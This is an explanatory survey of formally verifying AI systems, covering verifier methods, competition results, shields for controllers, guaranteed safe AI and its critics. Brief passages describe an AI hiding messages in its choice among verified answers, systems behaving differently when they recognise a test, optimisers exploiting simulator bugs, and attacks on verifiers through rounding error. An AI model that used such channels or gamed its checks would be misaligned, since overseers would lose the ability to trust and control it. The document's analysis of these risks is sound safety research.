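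Most of the improvement came from rejecting fewer good specifications. In Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, the two-step method caught only 88.4 per cent of mismatches, while the single model with the list caught 95.9 per cent. Missing more mismatches in order to reject fewer good specifications would be a poor choice for a safety-critical system, where a missed defect usually does more harm than an unnecessary review. The benefit also depends on the model, and with the strongest judge, a variant of the two-step method scored at most about a point higher than a single call with the list.

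### How well language models formalise requirements

Agarwal and colleagues asked language models to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest website. The models could run a verifier and revise their work. The researchers tested each specification on correct and incorrect cases, including "hacks", which are inputs that contestants devised to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 77.8 per cent of the problems. Other frontier models passed on 51.1 to 57.8 per cent, and open-source models on 21.5 to 25.5 per cent. Models often failed to specify problems they could solve in code.

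These figures may be too high, because a specification could pass every test and still be wrong. Measured success fell as the researchers added more and different tests. Having a language model judge the specifications would have produced even higher figures, since it missed 26 per cent of the failures the tests caught.

The 10 per cent pass rate that Bisharat and colleagues report for TLA+ isn't directly comparable. Their models had one attempt and no feedback, and an otherwise good answer failed if its names didn't match those in a configuration file the model couldn't see. Supplying the names raised the rate to 18.7 per cent. Without them, the models passed on 25 per cent of basic specifications but only 2 per cent of harder ones.

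Some studies score a formula by how closely it resembles a reference formula, not by whether the two mean the same thing. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tests a system that translates requirements into temporal logic, and on academic benchmarks it counts a formula as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. This would reject "G a and G b" when the reference is "G (a and b)", although both mean that a and b always hold. Its other measure gives credit for overlapping symbols, so "F a" (eventually a) can get credit when the reference is "G a" (always a), although "F a" is a much weaker requirement.

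Benchmarks also contain faulty specifications. Amster and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark for verified programming whose creators reviewed its specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and a further sixth were poorly translated from the original task. Most of the specifications in these studies are short. Amster and colleagues did not test any too long to read in one go, where a missing condition would be hardest to spot.

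## Proving properties of a trained neural network

A specification gives no protection until somebody proves that a particular system meets it. For a trained neural network f, the claim to prove usually has this form:

for every input x in a region X, the output f(x) satisfies a condition ψ.

In the most common case, *local robustness*, X contains every picture within a small distance ε of a given picture, and ψ requires the network to give them all the same label. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates ψ. They prove the property by showing that no counterexample exists.

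A network with two inputs is enough to explain the main methods:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Each of the two terms is one neuron. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. The property is true because one term is always 0 and the other is the distance between the inputs, which can't exceed 1. A verifier has to prove this by a procedure that also works on much larger networks.

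### Bounding the output

The method that needs the least computation, *interval bound propagation*, calculates a range for each neuron, one layer at a time. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₂ − x₁. Each ReLU therefore lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5, so the verifier returns "unknown". For y to reach 2, x₁ would have to be greater than x₂ and less than x₂ at the same time. Interval bound propagation can't rule this out because it tracks each neuron's range but not how the neurons depend on the same inputs.

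The problem gets much worse in deeper networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) used intervals for some intermediate steps in networks with 256 neurons per layer. The resulting output bounds differed from those of a tighter method by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six.

The tighter method, *linear relaxation*, bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. It underlies the CROWN family of verifiers. If a ReLU's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

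λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the two terms are at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, the inputs cancel and leave y ≤ 1, which proves the property.

The verifier can choose the slope of the lower line. Suppose the property is instead that y never falls more than 0.5 below x₁ − x₂. With a slope of 0 for both neurons, the verifier can prove only that y ≥ 0, which would allow y to fall 1 below x₁ − x₂. With a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, it can prove that y ≥ x₁ − x₂, which is stronger than the property requires. A version called α-CROWN uses gradient steps to search for the best slopes. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so this optimiser has no errors to exploit, and searching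 harder can only make the proof tighter.

### Splitting into cases

For some true properties, no choice of slopes is good enough. Changing the plus sign in the example to a minus gives

w = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

This always equals x₁ − x₂, but linear relaxation can prove only that w exceeds x₁ − x₂ by at most 0.5. *Branch and bound* removes this gap by splitting the inputs into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first neuron returns its input and the other returns 0, so w = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ < x₂, the first neuron returns 0 and the other returns x₂ − x₁, so w is again x₁ − x₂. In a larger network, the verifier recalculates its bounds in each case and splits any case whose bounds are still too loose.

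The same split makes the interval method work on the original network. In each case, one term of y is 0 and the other is at most 1, so y ≤ 1.

A verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. Halving the range of each input gives four squares, and interval bounds are enough to prove y ≤ 1 on each. This works well for controllers with few inputs. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each one would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers for images usually split on neurons. The tool α,β-CROWN combines neuron splitting with linear relaxation and calculates bounds for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

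Solver-based methods treat the network as a set of equations. Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) gives each neuron's output its own variable and looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints and make y exceed 1.5. It might begin with x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 and an output of 0.76 for each neuron. Both outputs should be 0, so Reluplex corrects them one at a time and splits into cases only if the corrections keep undoing one another. Its successor, Marabou 2.0, adds up the errors, here 1.52, and tries to reduce the total to zero, which would give a real counterexample. NeuralSAT records impossible combinations, such as both neurons having positive outputs, and skips every later case that contains one of these combinations.

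### Why the exact problem is hard

Once a verifier fixes whether each neuron is on or off, a ReLU network is a linear function, and standard methods can check it quickly. But if n neurons could be either on or off within the input region, there may be 2ⁿ cases to check.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the Reluplex paper with proving that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is *NP-complete*. A fast method for this problem could therefore be used to quickly solve every problem whose positive answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

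The proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has variables that are either true (1) or false (0) and a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". It has a solution if some assignment of values satisfies every clause. For the example clause, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) returns 1 if an assignment breaks the clause and 0 otherwise. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, one per clause, so it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. Because the inputs can also be fractions, a second output sums ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) over all the variables. This sum is 0 when every variable is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0.

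NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are far easier. Each network in ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, has 300 neurons, which can be on or off in about 10⁹⁰ combinations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took seconds to days and that some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Bounds reduce the number of combinations to check, because they often show that a neuron stays on or off throughout a region and can rule out large groups of cases together.

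A verifier that finishes checking one network in seconds may still run out of time on another of the same size. Developers can avoid the exponential search by giving up completeness, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete.

### What current verifiers can settle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verification tools, in which the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025, one withdrew, and the competition used 25 benchmarks. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the competition used 30 benchmarks with 3,618 questions. α,β-CROWN won in both years.

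In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and disproving 1,182. The runner-up settled 92 per cent, and a deliberately simple tool without branch and bound settled 46 per cent. Nearly a third of the questions concerned two small sentence classifiers, and without them the winner's share falls to 91 per cent. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks.

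| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

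The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN proved every property in the VGGNet-16 benchmark, though some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers also contain more kinds of non-linear operation than a plain ReLU network, which makes them harder to bound.

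These shares depend on the choice of questions. The transformer benchmark excludes questions that a basic method could already settle, so 61.5 per cent is a success rate on hard cases. Progress in the competition is hard to measure from year to year because the benchmarks change, and Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks for that purpose.

Another benchmark uses six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 robustness questions about them and left about 5 per cent unsettled. Making one network wider raised its accuracy on unaltered images from 83.5 to 85.4 per cent, but the share of images proved to keep their correct label under small changes fell from 66.0 to 60.3 per cent. The wider network may not be less robust, because the share of unsettled questions rose from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent, enough to account for the whole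 fall.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

VNN-COMP 2026 recorded 1,135 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Of these, 955 came from Agate, an early-stage tool whose developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, and five other tools between 1 and 14. The winner had one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

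The true number of false proofs may be higher, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have been right, but a program that always returned "proved" would have got the same score. The benchmark's creators had removed most questions with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

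The competition's scoring is also a proxy. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150 and "unknown" scores zero. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the guess is more than about 94 per cent likely to count as correct, even though a guess has no value as a proof.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. This is encouraging evidence that AI systems can help build verifiers, but a clean competition record doesn't prove that a verifier is sound. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to produce a proof whenever they report that no counterexample exists. Such a proof would be the kind of certificate that Dalrymple and colleagues call for.

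### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verification algorithms assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round the result of each operation. Suppose a network adds 100 million to its input and then subtracts 100 million from the result. For inputs from 0 to 5, a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can correctly prove that the output never exceeds 5. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, the representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so 100,000,005 rounds to 100,000,008 and an input of 5 produces an output of 8.

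In 2021, Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that attackers can exploit this gap systematically. They searched for images that a complete verifier had declared robust for a trained classifier, but that the classifier could still misclassify after a permitted change. They also constructed networks that caused an incomplete verifier to certify false properties. Rounding errors are usually tiny, but an attacker can look for inputs so close to a decision boundary that a tiny error changes the label.

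Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the specification to within a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another reported a counterexample just outside the permitted input region, and both answers could count as correct. From 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses the specification by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. The reference calculation also rounds its results, so the verdict on a borderline case may change with the software version or processor.

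A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds at each step. PyRAT, which placed third in 2026, does this soundly on ordinary processors, according to its developers. The guarantee must also cover the program that runs the finished network, since adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result.

### Networks in a control loop

When a network controls a vehicle, its outputs affect its later inputs. ARCH-COMP, a companion competition to VNN-COMP, covers such systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, which had four tools and 12 benchmarks.

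In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration. When the car ahead brakes suddenly, the network must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance its car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, which comes to 52 metres at 30 metres per second. The proof has to cover five seconds of driving from all starting positions and speeds within given ranges.

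The network makes a new decision every tenth of a second, so the verifier has to follow 50 decisions. Each step starts from the verifier's estimate of where the cars could be, including any excess from earlier steps. If every step widened that estimate by 10 per cent, it would be 117 times as wide by the end. The tools limit this growth by using sets that record how the variables depend on one another.

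The other controllers that Sasaki and colleagues describe are small too. One steers a simple vehicle using a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. Another advises pilots on climbing and descending using nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The proofs also depend on the equations for the vehicles' motion, and sometimes on further simplifications. For example, the tool immrax models each controller as updating continuously, so its proof for the car applies to a slightly different system.

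In *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, Holzinger and Ladner judged all four tools repeatable. Repeatability makes the tools' results easier to check but doesn't show that the tools or the equations are correct.

### Transformers and language models

The number of possible text inputs to a language model is enormous. GPT-2, from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 4 × 10³⁷ sequences of just eight tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every permitted sequence. A verifier that examines the weights can check many inputs at once, but it needs a set of inputs that can be described compactly, such as all strings that fit a certain pattern.

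Limiting how steeply a model's output can change with its input would let one calculation cover all nearby inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* gives several reasons why this suits language models badly. Such limits measure distance between the vectors that represent the texts, not between the texts themselves. The resulting bounds become looser with every layer. The limits also prevent the model from attending sharply to one token and ignoring the rest, which it must do for exact, step-by-step tasks.

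*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether tiny changes to the vectors representing the text could change the next token in complete language models, including a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The method estimates how far the output could move and multiplies that estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were false. A factor of 2 left no known errors in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but it reduced the share of cases certified from 54 to 40 per cent for changes of size 0.002. Because the researchers chose the factor from experiments, these certificates are strong test results rather than proofs.

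The safeNLP benchmark tests a property closer to what people care about. It includes a classifier that detects messages asking whether the user is talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can disclose what it is. The benchmark rewords each sentence in several ways, uses a language model to turn every version into a vector of 30 numbers, and draws a box around the vectors. A successful proof shows that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The proof covers only the classifier's 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produced the vectors, and a new rewording might fall outside the box. Even so, 662 of the 1,080 properties were false, meaning that the classifier gives a wrong label somewhere in the box.

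GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as the version of GPT-2 in these checks and more than two million times as many as the vision transformers at VNN-COMP. More memory can close part of this gap. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with about a billion weights, using 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor or half that on each of two. However, that network had only one hidden layer, so its bounds had few layers over which to loosen.

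Even a verifier that could handle GPT-3 would still be limited in the kind of property it could prove. A developer might want to prove that a model never helps anyone build a weapon, but nobody has a formal definition of such help that a verifier could apply to every possible conversation. A proof that the next token stays the same after a tiny change in the model's input vectors is almost no evidence that the model won't help, because the unchanged token could be the start of a harmful answer.

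### Certificates from random samples

*Randomised smoothing* works on much larger networks because it never examines their weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed it in its best-known form in 2019. The system adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Suppose that the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and that the top label has a probability p above one half. Then no change to the picture smaller than

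R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the most probable label. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

In the worst case for a given p, a flat boundary separates the noisy pictures that get the top label from those that don't. The original picture is then a distance R from the boundary, and any change smaller than R leaves more than half of the noisy copies on the side that gets the top label. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

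The formula is exact, but p has to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and calculated a lower limit for p with 99.9 per cent confidence. Even if every copy gets the same label, this limit is about 0.99993, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they certified correct labels for 49 per cent of the test pictures against changes of length 0.5.

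The method does not provide certainty. If p is too low to justify a certificate, each attempt still has a chance of up to 0.1 per cent of issuing one. Someone who could repeat the procedure a thousand times and keep the best result might have a 63 per cent chance of getting an unjustified certificate. Any certificate also applies only to the smoothed system, not to the original network, and the smoothed system has to run that network many times for each prediction.

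### Compact proofs from interpretability

Another approach uses knowledge of how a network works to shorten a proof. In 2024, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to return the largest number in a list and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, testing every list takes about 16.8 million runs and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof can use the fact that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof must then show how much more attention the model gives to a larger number than to a smaller one, which involves only 4,096 ordered pairs of values. It must also show that the other numbers can't disturb the copying too much.

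Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies and tested them on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small leftover effects in the weights with no apparent pattern. These effects may mostly cancel in practice, but a short proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all add up. Interval bounds become loose for much the same reason.

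Later in 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the idea to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so just 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran only three times as fast as trying them all, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained.

These proofs remove the sampling error of an ordinary test, but they bound only the average error. An accuracy of at least 95 per cent on the 16.8 million lists would still allow up to about 840,000 wrong answers, which an optimiser could find.

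### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has proposed using a network's internal structure to estimate its properties rather than prove them. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) discusses *heuristic estimates*, which treat quantities as unrelated by default and can be revised if someone finds an argument that the quantities are related.

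In the two-input network, suppose that x₁ and x₂ are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each neuron then has a positive output half the time. Treating the neurons as independent gives a 25 per cent chance that both are positive. An analyst who notices that one neuron's input is always the negative of the other's would revise this estimate to zero.

Such estimates can be accurate for averages but poor for rare events. The difference x₁ − x₂ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/6. If an analyst treats it as normally distributed, the estimated average of y is 0.326, close to the true value of one third. But the same assumption implies that y has about a 1 in 4,200 chance of exceeding 1.5, when in fact y can never be that large.

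Rare events matter most for safety because an optimiser may make them common. In 2024, Wu and Hilton compared ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models. One method extrapolated from the distribution of the model's internal values, and another searched for inputs that produce the rare output. Both were more accurate than ordinary random sampling, and the search was more accurate than the extrapolation.

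Heuristic estimates might eventually apply to networks too large for any proof, but they are not sound and can underestimate the chance of failure. If the two-input network failed whenever exactly one neuron was positive, the presumption of independence would give an estimated failure rate of 50 per cent, but the network would fail almost every time.

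## Proving that actions are safe relative to a world model

An engineer who can't prove anything useful about a large network can still check each action it proposes before the action takes effect. The check requires a world model, which describes the states each action can lead to, and a program called a *shield*, which blocks any action that could lead to a state with no safe way forward. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). The network can be any size, because the safety proof doesn't depend on the network's internals.

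### A shield for a train

Suppose a train is approaching a stop signal. Its state is a pair (d, v), where d is its distance from the signal and v is its speed, which can be 0, 1 or 2. At each step the driver changes the speed by at most 1, and the train then moves forward by its new speed. The specification requires that d never fall below 0, so the train may stop at the signal but not pass it.

The shield has to look more than one move ahead. From (2, 1), accelerating takes the train to (0, 2), where it has reached the signal but not passed it. The driver can then only slow to speed 1, which still takes the train past the signal on the next move. The shield therefore has to block the acceleration at (2, 1).

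To find all such states, the shield's designer calculates the set W of states from which the train can stay safe for ever:

1. Put every state that meets the specification now into W.
2. Remove any state in which no action is certain to lead to another state in W.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

In symbols, W₀ is the set of states with d ≥ 0, and Wᵢ₊₁ contains each state in Wᵢ that has some action whose possible results all lie in Wᵢ. The process must end if there are finitely many states, because every pass except the last removes at least one state. The final set is a *fixed point*, meaning that another pass would leave it unchanged.

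For the train, the first pass removes only (0, 2) and the second removes nothing. The table shows which speeds the shield then allows at the next step.

| Distance to signal | From speed 0 | From speed 1 | From speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Lost |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

A faster train shows why the passes have to repeat. With a top speed of 3, the first pass removes (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 3). The second pass also removes (2, 3), because even if the driver brakes there, the train ends up in (0, 2).

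The guarantee follows by induction. The train starts in W, every state in W has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads back into W. The argument does not depend on the reward or on how strongly training has optimised the policy. If the model is right, a shielded train would stop at the signal even if its policy had been trained for a billion steps to run it.

A train that never moves also meets the specification, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the system is useful. The calculation also requires a lot of computation when many things can vary at once. Ten trains with 100 possible distances and three speeds each have about 6 × 10²⁴ joint states. Designers of larger shields therefore look for a compact description of the safe set, which for a single train is d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

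### What a wrong model costs

Many world models predict a probability for each outcome instead of a single result. If, for every state and action, the model's probability for any set of next states is within ε of the true probability, then its estimate of the probability of an unsafe event over H steps is off by at most Hε.

To see why, imagine a run whose first i steps follow the real world and whose remaining steps follow the model. Let pᵢ be the probability of an unsafe event in that run, so that p₀ is the model's figure and p_H is the true one. The runs for pᵢ₋₁ and pᵢ follow different rules only at step i. Whatever happened before that step, and whatever would follow it, changing the probabilities of one step by at most ε changes the chance of an unsafe event by at most ε. Adding up the H changes gives

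|p_H − p₀| ≤ |p₁ − p₀| + |p₂ − p₁| + … + |p_H − p_{H−1}| ≤ Hε.

If ε is one in a million and H is 10,000, the error can reach 1 per cent, so a system that is perfectly safe in the model may have a 1 per cent chance of an accident in reality. The actual risk can come close to this limit. If every step carried a one-in-a-million risk that the model left out, the risk over 10,000 steps would be 0.995 per cent.

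A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 10,000 in under 17 minutes. Keeping the total error below 1 per cent for a year of continuous operation would require an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Testing can't easily establish such figures. Even an ε of one in a million would take millions of accident-free trials for each action in each state.

A designer can avoid needing such precise probabilities by using a model that deliberately allows more outcomes than can actually occur. Nora Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls this a *sound overapproximation*. The model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as the outcomes it allows always include what does happen. Ammann's example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees.

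Suppose that on wet rails a moving train can travel up to one unit further than its speed at each step. The designer needs to know only this limit, not how far the train will actually slide. Repeating the calculation with this model shows that (1, 2) is lost as well as (0, 2), and that a train at speed 1 may accelerate only when it is at least five units from the signal, instead of three. On dry rails the stricter rule is still safe but wastes time.

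Too much caution in the model makes the guarantee worthless, though. If the model allowed for slides of up to 100 units, a stationary train couldn't set off unless the signal was at least 101 units away. The approach is therefore practical only if designers can find models that allow for everything that can really happen and still let the system do its job.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

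In the 1990s, Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design a system for stopping aircraft as they land. Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) how some evolved controllers got perfect scores by applying an enormous braking force. The force would have been disastrous in reality, but the number was too large for the simulator to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or its pilot.

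Few randomly chosen controllers would have triggered this bug, so the simulator could have passed many ordinary tests. Selection favoured the controllers that triggered it because the bug raised their scores. A plan's predicted value is a proxy for its real value, and a search for the best plan in a model will also find plans whose value the model overestimates.

A shield blocks actions that are unsafe according to the world model, but a policy can still exploit actions that the model wrongly classifies as safe. Optimisation can also push the policy towards the edge of the safe set, where small errors in the model do the most damage.

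Suppose the train's brakes fail 1 per cent of the time, leaving the speed unchanged for one step, and the model leaves this out. A policy that earns more for getting closer to the signal starts from rest at a distance of 10, reaches the signal by moving at speeds 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and brakes to a halt there. The shield permits every step. But the policy brakes at (1, 2) and again at (0, 1), and a failure at either point carries the train past the signal, so the chance of passing it is 1.99 per cent.

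A more cautious policy moves at speeds 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, then stops one unit short. It takes the same time and can recover from any single brake failure, so it passes the signal only about 0.03 per cent of the time. Both policies are perfectly safe in the model, but the reward for getting closer favours the one that is about 67 times more likely to pass the signal.

The bound Hε still holds here, with ε = 0.01, but only because ε limits the error in every state and action. A model that is accurate on average over past data may have much larger errors in the states that an optimised policy visits.

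### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues generalise this approach under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. A verifier must guarantee that the system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. The shielded train is a small example, with the rules of motion as its world model and the fixed-point calculation as its verifier.

Under their definition, the model should also include every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification, and should overestimate the range of possible effects where it can't be exact. The specification should reflect how much risk society is willing to accept, which people should ideally decide together. It may rely on a formal definition of harm or name particular states to avoid.

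Dalrymple and colleagues expect this kind of guarantee to become increasingly important once systems substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Their main reason is that test results may not hold over a long period of use, or if a system can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

The paper grades each component on a scale. The scale for world models runs from no explicit model, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect and causal models that experts have audited, to models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics. The scale for specifications runs from no specification to one that encodes everything people want in every context. The levels for verifiers correspond to different guarantees, and Ammann gives examples of several.

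| Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|
| Proof that a statement is true | Subsystems A and B never operate at the same time |
| Proof of a limit on a probability (levels 8 and 9) | The chance that subsystem C exceeds 15°C is at most 1 per cent |
| Proof that an estimate will converge on a valid limit (levels 6 and 7) | The current estimate of the limit is 1 per cent, and it becomes more trustworthy with more computation |
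| No quantitative guarantee (level 0) | None |

A risk estimate that is still converging can be too low because the calculation has missed an entire way of failing. Developers who use such estimates to choose between policies may select one because the calculation missed its failures.

In the arrangement Ammann describes, the AI proposes an action or a solution, which takes effect only after it passes verification. A capable AI might still use its choice among acceptable answers to send a hidden message. If 1,024 answers meet the specification, choosing one can convey 10 bits. Ammann therefore suggests proving that the answer is unique, so that the AI can convey only one bit, by giving the answer or declining to. Many practical problems have more than one good answer, and for these she suggests limiting how much information the choice can convey.

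Short time horizons make verification easier. In the *black-box simplex* design, an advanced controller runs alongside a simpler backup. The verifier only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the system stays in states from which the backup could still keep it safe. It doesn't have to show that the advanced controller will always be safe. If the train's backup always brakes, the states from which it can keep the train safe are exactly those that the shield treats as safe. A short horizon also makes Hε small for each check, but the risk still adds up over thousands of checks.

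Operators can also watch for signs that the model is wrong. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the rubber and the ball was hard to simulate, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. Nobody has proved a limit on the error of this approximation, but a monitor could compare the ball's predicted motion with its actual motion and switch to a backup controller if they diverged.

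Monitoring can be useful even when there is a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor tests the model. A critic of Ammann's essay, who supports monitoring, goes too far in calling it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". But a monitor helps only if it leaves enough time to react. If the brakes fail at (3, 2), the train can still stop, but if they fail at (1, 2), the monitor detects the error after the train has passed the signal.

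### Physics, biology and missing data

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world in symbols precisely enough to get strong guarantees about it. NASA engineers formally verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof ruled out failures caused by bugs in the program, but it didn't cover the landing, or even a faulty transistor in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Eliminating every software failure would therefore reduce a 50 per cent failure rate only to about 40 per cent.

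Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, responded to Dickson online. He points out that people trust millions of bridges, some of them hundreds of years old, because engineers know which rules produce safe designs and where those rules apply. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory helped cut the rate to under 0.4 per cent. Omohundro proposes writing the design rules in a formal language so that a program can prove that a new bridge follows them.

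Another participant in the discussion objected that these rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that obeyed every rule and still failed. This is again the problem of optimising against a proxy, in this case the design rules. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful AI adversaries, and he wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries.

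That is a real improvement on testing, but the guarantee depends on whether the class includes the attacks that matter. One of Omohundro's examples shows how hard this is. In a digital model of a computer, reading one memory cell doesn't change its neighbours. An attack called Rowhammer reads certain cells so often that electrical interference flips nearby bits, and attackers can use this to extract cryptographic keys. A proof about the digital model would not cover this attack, which happens in the physical layer underneath. Omohundro suggests adding a model of the electrical effects and proving that programs never produce the dangerous access patterns.

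He also argues, citing Gödel's completeness theorem, that any safety property a system has must have a proof. The theorem applies to statements that are true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. If the axioms leave out a fact that safety depends on, a system can be safe even though its safety can't be proved from those axioms.

Dickson says that no engineered system in the physical world has the kind of guarantee Omohundro hopes for. One partial exception is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues verified part of it using a model of how aircraft move. According to a participant in the discussion, the model assumes that aircraft respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical faults. The result is useful, but it is closer to what Dickson expects from formal methods than to a proof that aircraft won't collide.

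The disagreement is sharper in biology. Dickson considers a machine that makes DNA, with a proof that nothing it makes can harm people. He argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection, saying that such a proof would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

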